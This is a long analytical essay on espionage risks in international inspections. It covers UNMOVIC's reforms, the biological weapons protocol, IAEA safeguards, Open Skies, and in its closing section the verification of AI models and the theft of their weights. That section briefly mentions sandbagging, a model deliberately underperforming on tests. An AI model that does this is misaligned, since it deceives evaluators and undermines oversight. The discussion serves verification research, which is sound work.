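Blix's plan for UNMOVIC, which the United Nations (2000) issued on 6 April, changed who paid the inspectors. Governments had seconded most of UNSCOM's staff, but most of UNMOVIC's would be UN employees bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC could also call on a roster of outside specialists, whom it would train in advance and put on UN contracts while they served. It would accept experts provided free by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

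These rules would have made it harder to repeat the inspection of June 1996, when nine CIA paramilitary operators joined one team. The CIA would have had to get each of them through UN recruitment or persuade Blix to accept them free of charge. The plan also called for recruits from as many countries as possible, so that one government could less easily dominate a team. Blix admitted in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000) that some parts of the world, notably Africa, had few experts on these weapons.

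Ekeus thought people were exaggerating the difference. He told Arms Control Today that UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors had exactly the same duties under their contracts as other UN field staff. That is a fair point about the contracts, but incentives also matter. An inspector whose salary and next job come from the Pentagon has reasons to please it, whatever his contract says. UN pay weakens those reasons for permanent staff, but less so for a specialist on the roster who will be back at a national laboratory in a few months.

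UN employment is hardly an obstacle to an agent who can do the job well and report home in secret. Blix said of UNMOVIC's staff that "if I find individuals working for other agencies, I will throw them out", but UNMOVIC's organisation chart shows no counterintelligence post like the one at the On-Site Inspection Agency to help find them. Hatt assumed that intelligence analysts would stay in touch with their old agencies, at least informally. He advised inspectorates to pay the analysts, so that they knew whom they worked for, but still to allow for their national loyalties.

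### Intelligence in, nothing out

Blix had the impression that intelligence had reached UNSCOM through many channels and that different groups had handled it. At UNMOVIC, only he and the head of a small Office for Outside Information would receive it. The head of the office would judge whether a tip was credible. To protect its source, the agency that supplied the tip would decide whether anyone else could use it. UNMOVIC would give the agencies nothing in return, a rule that would have barred Ritter from taking U-2 photographs to Israel.

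Blix also gave up eavesdropping. In *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification in Arms Control*, a lecture to trainee inspectors, Blix (2000) promised that UNMOVIC would not use it even if the Council's resolutions allowed it. This was probably the most effective of the reforms, because it left UNMOVIC with no recordings to send to foreign codebreakers. But UNMOVIC also lost a source that had taught UNSCOM a good deal about how Iraq hid things.

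Blix knew that the ban on giving intelligence back had a gap. UNMOVIC could tell the agencies what it was interested in, because otherwise they would not know what to send. If UNMOVIC asked the CIA about a particular barracks, the CIA would learn that the site interested the inspectors. It could then have a satellite overhead to see who left when they arrived, without anyone breaking the rule. As a member of the Security Council, the United States would also learn something from the reports UNMOVIC sent the Council every three months. Blix noted that the IAEA's safeguards agreements, by contrast, require it to keep what countries tell it confidential.

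UNMOVIC staff would learn about planned inspections and the data behind them only if they needed to. Blix told the trainees not to seek knowledge of Iraq's conventional forces unless it bore on banned weapons, and to keep confidential anything they learned by accident. These instructions addressed one of the worst charges against UNSCOM, that its folders on individual buildings had become target folders for the bombing of December 1998. But UNMOVIC needed similar information to plan its own searches, and a confidentiality rule would not stop someone who meant to steal it.

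### Equipment and oversight

If the Post's account is right, the antennas could be hidden because UNSCOM relied on governments for equipment. UNMOVIC received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales and could buy the equipment it needed. Its own technical division would install and maintain that equipment, so it would not have to let a government's technicians run its cameras.

But UNMOVIC could still accept gifts, and the plan did not require anyone to open devices and check for unauthorized parts. Buying equipment only partly solves the problem, because an intelligence agency may compromise the manufacturer before the sale. Iraqi engineers would have had good reason to look for a hidden antenna, but UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's privileges, so Iraq still could not examine the inspectors' equipment.

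The Council also created a College of Commissioners to advise the chairman and review UNMOVIC's work at least every three months. UNSCOM's chairmen had approved secret operations that only a few colleagues knew about, and a board of outsiders might have questioned them. But UNSCOM had had commissioners too, including Hatt, and they had not prevented the spying. The British inquiry describes UNMOVIC as controlled by the College, but Blix did not have to take the advice of its 16 members. Amorim's panel had suggested that a diplomat from a non-permanent member of the Council might preside, and that the College might hear Iraqi complaints about inspections. In the plan, Blix presided and the College had no stated role in complaints.

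Blix followed the pattern he had set at the IAEA when he drew up these rules. He told Arms Control Today that he was not exactly sure what UNSCOM had done, had not investigated its practices and did not think he needed to. An inquiry into the camera relays might have persuaded him to require that donated equipment be taken apart before anyone used it.

### Would UN staff know enough?

Many critics worried less about spies than about losing the people who understood Iraq's weapons. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. The Council had removed from the final draft of resolution 1284 a clause explicitly allowing UNMOVIC to hire UNSCOM's inspectors. The Arms Control Association reported fears that the new inspectors would be worse at spotting contradictions in Iraq's declarations. Experts on nerve agents or missile engines are also likely to work for a government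 already, and may not want to leave for a UN contract.

Some governments wanted an entirely new staff, but Blix chose to mix old and new. UNSCOM's remaining inspectors could compete for jobs with everyone else, and their knowledge of Iraq would count in their favour. The roster let UNMOVIC use specialists who did not want to leave their careers. This was a sensible compromise, but it brought back people still attached to national weapons laboratories, and the reforms were supposed to reduce their number.

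The Washington Institute, an American think tank, objected that the new structure reduced the inspectorate's independence and would put the emphasis on "supervising the executive chairman rather than controlling Iraq". It credited Blix with resisting Council members who wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced inspectors out. These members could have weakened UNMOVIC in the name of impartiality, and UN contracts would not have stopped them.

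There was also a risk that intelligence agencies would send less if they got nothing back. Hatt wrote that they "always begrudge sharing" with international bodies, and that without mutual trust they send little, or strip out the useful parts. Blix replied that the same system had worked at the IAEA. An agency gets no intelligence in return under his rules, but it gains some protection because it knows exactly who will see its secrets.

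### How Baghdad saw the inspectors

American forces captured recordings of Saddam's meetings after the 2003 invasion, so researchers can check how much the fear of spying affected Iraq's decisions. Those who have used the Iraqi records disagree on the answer.

One view is that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam. Coe and Vaynman support this with their finding that nearly all the obstruction concerned his palaces and security services. The Iraqis also knew more than UNSCOM realised. They listened to the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls, obtained copies of their faxes, and had learned by early 1998 at the latest that Israel was helping the inspectors.

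*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the recordings and of later CIA assessments, puts more weight on despair about sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" for them. In March 1997, American Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers more than once that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Shortly before his final break with UNSCOM in 1998, he assured them that no weapons were left, saying "We have nothing; not even one screw."

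The two explanations fit different decisions. Despair about sanctions explains why Iraq ended cooperation altogether in August 1998, when it had little to gain from any inspector, even an honest one. It doesn't explain as well why some visits caused much more trouble than others. Ekeus told Arms Control Today that Iraq made relatively few complaints about daily monitoring at known factories, and that the confrontations came when inspectors searched undeclared places. Fear for Saddam's safety would produce this pattern, but so would a wish to hide old weapons records from inspectors.

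The fears also reinforced each other. After Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995, Iraq released many of its remaining documents, and UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden them, which led inspectors to military sites and palaces. According to a CIA assessment quoted in the study, the Iraqis took the investigation as proof that the United States was using the weapons issue to bring about regime change. They had not seen the evidence American newspapers published in 1999, but some of their suspicions were correct. The study accepts that Iraq had stronger reasons to see the inspections as a threat to Saddam's rule from 1998, when overthrowing him became declared American policy.

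An inspectorate that never spied would therefore have given Iraq one less reason to obstruct it, but it could not have promised that sanctions would end or that the United States would leave Saddam in power.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after the Council passed a tougher resolution and while American troops were gathering to invade. They left in March 2003, just before the invasion began. Blix later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people for the inspectors to interview, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*. UNMOVIC found missiles that flew about 30 kilometres farther than allowed, and began to destroy them. It found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons, and after the war American investigators found no active programmes.

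The threat of invasion is a better explanation than the new rules for why Iraq became so helpful, because Iraq had rejected the rules for almost three years. The Iraqis also still suspected the inspectors. In a speech in January 2003, Saddam accused them of intelligence work and complained that they were collecting the names of Iraqi scientists. In February the head of Iraq's military industries told colleagues that foreigners wanted to use those scientists as "tools for their hostile intentions".

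No operation like the NSA's receivers or the hidden antennas is publicly known from UNMOVIC's time in Iraq. That is mildly encouraging, but the inspections lasted less than four months, and the United States was about to occupy the country and may have had little use for bugs in UN equipment. An operation could also have gone unreported, as the antennas did for years.

The intelligence UNMOVIC received was disappointing. Blix told the BBC after the war that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites the agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Iraq no longer had the weapons, so no agency could have told UNMOVIC where to find them. Critics had predicted that agencies would hold back if they received nothing in return, but the poor results do not show that this happened.

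### Listening to the inspectors' offices

UNMOVIC's rules governed only its own staff, so a government could get around them by spying on the UN directly. In February 2004 Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet over the war, told BBC radio that British intelligence had spied on Annan and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. Prime Minister Tony Blair called her remarks irresponsible but would neither confirm nor deny them.

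Butler then told Australian radio that the Americans, British, French and Russians had all listened to his private conversations when he ran UNSCOM and had informants on his staff. Blix told the Guardian that he had suspected bugs in his office and his New York home, though he had no proof. He had asked UN security staff to search for them and had held sensitive conversations in restaurants or on the street.

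Blix had firmer grounds for suspicion in another case. He said that about two weeks before the invasion, John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, showed him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix believed the photographs could only have come from inside UNMOVIC, but when he asked Wolf how he had got them, Wolf would not tell him. If Blix was right, someone had either intercepted UNMOVIC's files or passed them to Washington, despite the rule that no information should flow back.

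## Three later American decisions: germ weapons, nuclear safeguards and Open Skies

While UNMOVIC was waiting to enter Iraq, American officials were deciding how much access foreigners should have in the United States. They rejected inspections of germ research in 2001, but accepted nuclear inspections that they could refuse at will. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which had let Russian crews photograph the whole country from the air.

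### The germ weapons draft

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 a group of governments began negotiating a protocol that would add them, and in spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. When the group met in Geneva that July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part wanted to finish the protocol from that text, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States would not support the text, even with changes.

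The draft required each country to declare its larger biodefence sites, its laboratories for the most dangerous germs and some of its production plants. Staff of a new international body would visit a few of these sites, chosen at random. Pearson and colleagues calculated that a country could receive at most seven such visits a year, each by up to four people for up to two days. The hosts would control what the visitors saw, and the visitors could not take samples. A government that suspected a violation could also ask for an investigation, including at an undeclared site.

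International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) reproduces Mahley's speech, which dealt more with weak verification than with secrets. He said that thousands of American facilities, and perhaps tens of thousands, could make germs for weapons, and that no distinctive features would give them away. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had told Congress two weeks earlier that such facilities included breweries and yoghurt makers. The draft protocol covered only a small share of them, and the visitors would see only a random sample of that share. Mahley added that American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful information.

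He then turned to the risk for the United States, which had the largest biodefence programme that any country in the talks had described. If governments had to declare only some of their biodefence work, a cheat could hide weapons research in the rest. If they had to declare all of it, Mahley said, the risk to American secrets would become "truly unbearable". In Coe and Vaynman's model, no agreement is possible in such a case.

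At a press conference that day, a reporter asked whether the United States expected to give away more information than it gained. Mahley replied that this was the wrong way to put it, according to the transcript in Washington File's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that secrets would be at some risk, and that whatever the United States learned in return would not help it judge whether other countries were complying. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) quotes an unnamed senior official in Washington as saying that the draft had "zero benefits" and that it endangered biodefence, company secrets and export controls. If the benefit was zero, even a slight risk of espionage would have been enough reason to reject the draft, so we can't tell from the official statements how serious the agencies thought that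 risk was.

### What the biodefence programme had to hide

Six weeks later the New York Times described some of the secrets. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and with harmless substances in place of germs. Pentagon experts had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy. The Pentagon also planned to have a contractor in Ohio engineer a more potent form of anthrax, to test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers worked against it. The draft would probably have given inspectors access to the Ohio laboratory. Officials told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting it.

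This secrecy had a good security justification. If the vaccine failed against the new strain, an enemy who learned of this would know which strain to make. Mahley had told Congress on 10 July that publishing details of biodefence work could give a terrorist "a roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities", according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

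But the projects' legality was also disputed. One State Department official argued that the Convention's ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House disagreed, because the purpose was defensive. Some officials from the Clinton administration, which had begun the research, admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run all three projects at once.

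These secrets, unlike those in the missile plants and the stealth aircraft hangar, bore directly on whether the United States was keeping the treaty. Managed access is not meant to protect such secrets, and an inspector who asked about the model bomb would have been doing her job. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, told Miller and colleagues that the government should do such research openly. He called the secret work, as they described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal".

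The secret projects cannot explain the whole decision. Mahley said he had raised the same objections since 1995, and the CIA did not start its bomb project until 1997. The Clinton White House did not know the full extent of the research, so it could hardly have based its own doubts about the protocol on that research. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, seems about right in calling the unwillingness to open these projects to international scrutiny "an additional reason" for the rejection.

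### Would managed access have been enough?

American officials also said they were protecting companies. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), Representative John Tierney described the fear that spies would join the inspection teams to steal drug companies' secrets. Mahley agreed that the draft had not removed this concern. In Geneva he said that even a plant's capacity could be useful to a competitor, because it showed how large a market the company expected.

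He denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, an article supporting the draft, argued that officials had themselves encouraged the companies to complain and used the complaints to avoid stating the government's own concerns. She cited no document to prove this, but the New York Times soon showed that the government did have unstated concerns.

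Supporters of the draft replied that managed access would protect both kinds of secret. Pearson and colleagues listed 11 practice visits by other governments, two of them to biodefence sites in Spain and Australia, and concluded that the risk was minimal. American drug and food companies were already used to inspectors, since the Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year.

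The critics could also quote American officials. In September 2000 Mahley had told Congress that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention had not cost the United States any sensitive information, and that he was confident of protecting biological sites equally well. Susan Koch of the Defense Department said the same day that about 215 chemical inspectors had taken part in monitoring at the department's sites, including more than 270 visits and inspections (Washington File, *DOD Official on Status of Biological Weapons Convention*, 2000). To the best of the department's knowledge, she said, they had learned nothing sensitive that they should not have.

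This is good evidence for managed access, but it is not conclusive. The inspectors had mostly gone to places that stored chemical weapons or had once made them, and they had come to see those weapons. Secret research laboratories would have been harder to show safely. Koch and Mahley were also defending the American negotiating position, six months before Tóth's text came out. Washington had wanted no more than 20 routine visits to any country in five years, but Tóth's draft would have allowed up to 35.

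Mahley also objected to managed access itself. He argued that so many ordinary features of a biological plant could reveal trade secrets that companies would often have to restrict visitors. The restrictions might then make an innocent plant look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. The company could clear its name only by revealing the secrets it had tried to protect. The British practice inspections of 1990 give this some support, because inspectors became more suspicious when hosts held things back. But a visitor who is checking a declaration, rather than investigating an accusation, has less reason to treat restricted access as a sign of guilt.

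American negotiators had weakened the draft to protect secrets. According to Rosenberg, they insisted on leaving many biodefence sites out of the declarations, banning samples during visits and letting the host control access. American officials then complained that the text omitted relevant sites and could not be used to detect cheating. Concern for secrecy was therefore one of the stated objections to the draft, and it had also helped to cause the weakness that Mahley gave as the main objection.

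If Mahley was right that no inspections could work, these concessions made little difference. Leonard, testifying beside him in July, thought Mahley was too pessimistic. He accepted that the protocol would not catch cheats reliably, but believed it would deter some of them, because they could not be sure of cleaning up every trace or keeping every scientist from defecting. As evidence he cited UNSCOM, whose inspectors had asked Iraq why it had bought so much material for growing germs and were told that someone had added a zero to the purchase order by mistake.

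In this exchange in Washington that summer, a supporter of inspections cited UNSCOM as a success. Mahley did not mention UNSCOM in his speech of 25 July or at his press conference, though the eavesdropping had been public for two and a half years.

Counterintelligence was one of several motives for rejecting the protocol in 2001, and the record does not show that it was decisive. American governments had doubted since the early 1990s that anyone could verify compliance with the Convention, and officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. Rosenberg believed the real motive was the Bush administration's hostility to arms control treaties. That hostility may have made the rejection more sweeping, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the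 worries about biodefence weaknesses and company secrets had apparently not changed.

### Nuclear inspections with a right of refusal

The United States was more willing to accept inspectors from the IAEA. Before the 1990s they mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. Rich Hooper, who managed the system's reform, compared this in UNIDIR's journal to a financial audit, which can show that the accounts are correct without showing that they are complete. Iraq had exposed this weakness by running a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which governments declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples.

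The United States signed its own version in June 1998. It accepted the terms of the model but added a national security exclusion, which lets it keep the IAEA away from any activity "with direct national security significance" and from places or information connected with such activities. The Arms Control Association says the United States has sole discretion over when to use the exclusion.

A government site might have a civilian research reactor next to a laboratory that works on warheads. Under the exclusion, American officials can leave the laboratory out of their declaration and refuse any IAEA request to see it, without having to offer other evidence. They can still let inspectors visit the reactor and use managed access to limit what they do there, for example by keeping them on a route that does not pass the laboratory. Managed access can also protect commercial secrets and information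 that would help another country build a bomb.

The Arms Control Association reported that Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defence, told senators that the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". In the 1980s American negotiators had used a phrase close to "anytime, anyplace" to describe the inspections they wanted to carry out in the Soviet Union.

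Senators still wanted assurance that officials would be ready to use these rights. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the agreement by 19 votes to none, and recommended two conditions and eight understandings in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The full Senate gave its consent on 31 March 2004. The first condition, which the Senate set out in the Congressional Record, required the President to promise Congress before ratification that regulations on the exclusion would be in force, and agencies would have rules for managed access, within 180 days of ratification. The second required the government to assess what inspectors could learn at sensitive sites. Congress then had to pass a law to put the agreement into effect, and the United States did not complete ratification until January 2009.

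A nuclear-armed state could accept inspections on these terms because they did not have to detect any violation. In Japan or Germany, inspectors check that nobody is secretly turning nuclear material into bombs. The United States already has bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept any inspections. When President Bush sent the agreement to the Senate, he pointed out that the United States had offered since 1967 to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those of direct national security significance (Bush (2002), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

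Washington mainly wanted to persuade other countries to accept the stronger inspections. Susan Burk of the State Department said inspections in the United States served a "political purpose". The inspections also addressed a complaint from countries without nuclear weapons that their civilian nuclear companies had to put up with inspectors while their American competitors did not. According to the U.S. Code, the United States joined partly to open its civilian nuclear activities to the same inspections those countries faced.

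The risk seemed small. Senator Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration had assured the committee that the IAEA was very unlikely to inspect anything in the United States. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads, testified that the Energy Department had a great deal of experience hosting the IAEA while protecting secrets (Brooks (2004), in *Oral Statement by Linton Brooks*).

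The same exclusion would defeat the agreement's purpose in a country that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, because the country could hide a bomb programme by calling it a matter of national security. The IAEA's model allows such countries managed access but no exclusion.

Counterintelligence concerns determined the terms of this agreement, though the United States joined for diplomatic reasons. Bush told the Senate that he was confident in the agreement given the rights to invoke the exclusion and manage access, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Senate accepting it without those rights. UNSCOM cannot have inspired the exclusion, which continued a policy from 1967 and was in the text seven months before newspapers reported the eavesdropping. Bush, Lugar and Esper did not mention UNSCOM in the passages where they defended the exclusion.

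### Russian cameras over the United States

The Open Skies Treaty contained no national security exclusion. NATO members and former members of the Soviet bloc signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. Each country could send unarmed aircraft to photograph any part of another's territory. The host could restrict a flight for safety reasons but not to hide a base. President Eisenhower had proposed a similar arrangement to the Soviet Union in 1955, and Khrushchev had dismissed it as a plan for espionage.

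Since the treaty's authors could not keep Russian crews away from secret places, they limited what the crews could record:

| Safeguard | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Resolution limits | Ordinary and video cameras could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, heat sensors 50 centimetres and radar three metres |
| Certification | Experts from other member countries examined each type of aircraft and its sensors, and checked test images against the limits |
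| Notice | Russia announced its arrival at least 72 hours ahead, and American officials normally saw the route at least a day before the flight |
| Escorts | American officers inspected the aircraft before the flight and travelled on board |
| Shared images | The United States received a copy of the images, and other members could buy them |

A resolution of 30 centimetres is enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but not to read a number plate. The last safeguard was unusual because it let American analysts see exactly what the Russians had photographed on a flight, whereas the host at a missile plant could not look at the inspectors' notes. The analysts could not control what Russia then did with the pictures.

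Russian aircraft used film at first. The members later agreed on rules for digital cameras, and in early 2016 Russia asked to fly them over the United States. Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, warned in a letter to Congress that the flights had become an important part of Russian intelligence collection and could cover vital infrastructure as well as military bases. That March, General Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that he would like to deny Russia the new capability. He worried about how much data digital cameras could gather and what analysts could do with it.

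Supporters of the treaty, including State Department officials, answered that the 30-centimetre limit applied to digital cameras too. By then companies were selling satellite pictures about as sharp, and Russia had its own spy satellites. Supporters also pointed out that a base commander who knew the flight route could move sensitive equipment indoors.

These replies deal well with the fear that Russia would see much finer detail, but less well with Stewart's point. Digital images are quicker to process than film and easier to combine with other data. An aircraft can also fly beneath clouds that would block a satellite's view. Still, the flights probably added only modestly to what Russian satellites and commercial pictures already showed. The public record contains no example of a secret that Russia learned only from an Open Skies flight, though the agencies may hold classified examples.

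In May 2018 Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to a senator that Russia was violating the Open Skies treaty but that staying in it was in America's best interest. In September American officials at first refused to certify the digital camera equipment on a newer Russian aircraft, the Tu-214, but they approved it later that month.

### Why Washington left Open Skies

On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. Most of his reasons concerned Russian restrictions on other countries' flights. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It had also banned them within ten kilometres of its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in September 2019 it had refused to let a flight pass over a large military exercise. Russia defended the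 Kaliningrad limit by saying an earlier flight had disrupted civilian air traffic.

Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with conventional missiles. This resembles the charge that American planners had used UNSCOM's building folders, but Pompeo did not mention UNSCOM.

Espionage probably strengthened the case for leaving but did not decide it. Haney and Stewart had given their warnings four years earlier, and the United States had stayed in the treaty under both Obama and Trump. No public evidence shows that the Russian flights became much more revealing after that. But Russia's refusal in 2019 was new, and the Trump administration had left the INF Treaty that August, also over Russian violations. Money mattered too, because the two American Open Skies aircraft dated from the 1960s. Esper,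 by then defence secretary, had told Congress in March 2020 that he would not pay to replace them until the government had decided whether to stay.

Withdrawing to stop espionage also meant giving up American flights over Russia. The United States had flown nearly 200 missions over Russia, and Russia about 70 over the United States. American satellites could make up for much of the loss, but many European allies had nothing comparable and had relied on the flights for pictures they could share openly. They stayed in the treaty and said they regretted the American decision, although they agreed that Russia had broken the rules.

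The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. The Biden administration decided the following May not to rejoin, again citing Russian violations, and Russia left in December 2021.

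## Foreign inspectors with access to model weights

The Open Skies Treaty limited how much detail Russian cameras could record over the United States, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole model. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that developers adjust to train a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips. No arms control treaty yet provides for inspections of AI models, but British officials already test American models before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model's weights.

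### What an inspector would need to check

Suppose countries A and B agree that nobody may release an AI model until it has passed tests of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A laboratory in B declares a new model and reports that it passed. A's inspectors want to know whether the laboratory reported the result honestly, whether it trained the model as it claims, and whether B's data centres run that model or a more dangerous one.

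Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checks on declared models from the search for undeclared ones. Most rules, they find, lead to much the same task, which is to identify the models, data and code that a developer used so that someone can test them. How close the inspector has to get to the weights depends on the question:

| Question | One way to check | Who needs the weights |
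|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Set it tasks through an ordinary interface | Only the host, unless testers want to retrain the model |
| How did the developer train it? | Repeat part of the training and compare results | Whoever repeats it, who also needs the training data and code |
| Is the declared model the one in use? | Compare fingerprints of the files and repeat some answers | A computer that both sides trust |
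| Does the host have a hidden model? | Look for undeclared chips and data centres, and interview staff | Nobody, because there is no declared file to examine |

Testers can learn a good deal about a model's abilities by typing questions, as a customer would. But a model may deliberately perform badly when tested, which is called sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluation. A tester who has the weights can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Even then, nobody can determine a model's abilities just by examining its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, found that current methods of studying a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything to another party.

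Checking a model's training history exposes the most to inspectors. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An inspector could resume training from one checkpoint with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This would require access to several versions of the weights and to the data and code, which may be even more valuable than the weights because they could help a rival build the model's successor.

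### Why a copy is worth more than a glimpse

The engineer who glimpsed half-finished missiles in B's plant learned roughly how fast B built them, but her government would still have needed a factory, materials and years of testing to build such missiles itself. A government that obtains a model's weights can use the model without training it, as soon as it has the chips to run it.

An intelligence agency would not need many chips to run a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on superintelligent AI, puts the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would serve only a modest number of users, but an intelligence agency might not need more.

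Moving the file is also cheap. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits a second = 800 seconds

The theft takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second, so a slow connection is a real safeguard. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. In that time, a thief with a 1-megabit line could remove about 38 gigabytes, a fragment of little use that amounts to less than 4 per cent of the file.

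The safeguard has gaps. A thief could store each weight in half a byte, which would lower the model's quality somewhat but halve the time needed to transfer it. The host can limit only the inspectors' line, because it can't slow down the lines that serve its customers. A terabyte also fits on a fingernail-sized memory card, so searching the inspectors' bags is as important at a data centre as it was at a missile plant. The owner may never notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

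While an AI model is ahead of its rivals, one successful copy of its weights could give away most of what the host wanted to protect, even though the weights don't include the training data or the methods that produced them. A missile's design can stay useful for decades, but stolen weights lose value as other developers catch up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host refuses access once the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that access than by keeping the agreement. Access that lets an inspector copy the weights could reach that point at once, whereas a little more access to a missile plant usually reveals only a little more.

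Inspectors who never touch the model's weights could still collect its answers and use them to train an imitation. This takes a very large number of answers, so the host can guard against it by limiting how many questions inspectors ask. It is harder to guard against an inspector who uses the model for its intended purpose. Unlike a missile inspector, who can't fire the missile by looking at it, a tester who asks a model to find flaws in a computer system may leave with a list of real flaws.

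### British tests of American models

American officials seem to have had that last risk in mind in September 2026, when they interrupted Britain's access to new models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so what it may see and what it must keep confidential depend largely on what each company will agree to. Press reports of the dispute describe British officials testing models and do not mention any transfer of weights.

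On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the United States should go first "because they're American companies."

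Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access, including to partners abroad. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British. Stan adds, citing Bloomberg, that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

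The official's quoted remarks did not accuse the British of spying. If a model can find flaws in American computer systems, any foreigner free to use it could find them too, even if the testing programme is honest. The White House wanted time to repair the flaws first, which is a reasonable argument for a short delay. But the official also argued that the companies are American, and that would justify giving America priority even if the model could not find such flaws.

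Washington reversed the decision in October, and American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which was based on an article in the Telegraph. The interruption lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. If its testers could lose access at the request of a White House office, inspectors from a less friendly country could hardly rely on voluntary access.

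### The European Commission's legal powers

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that obliges companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model either to judge whether a company is complying, if its written answers are not enough, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole (European Commission, *Article 92*).

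The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may cover the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and include every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The regulation does not state whether the weights may leave the company's computers. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions each time it demands access, and those conditions would matter most to a company worried about theft.

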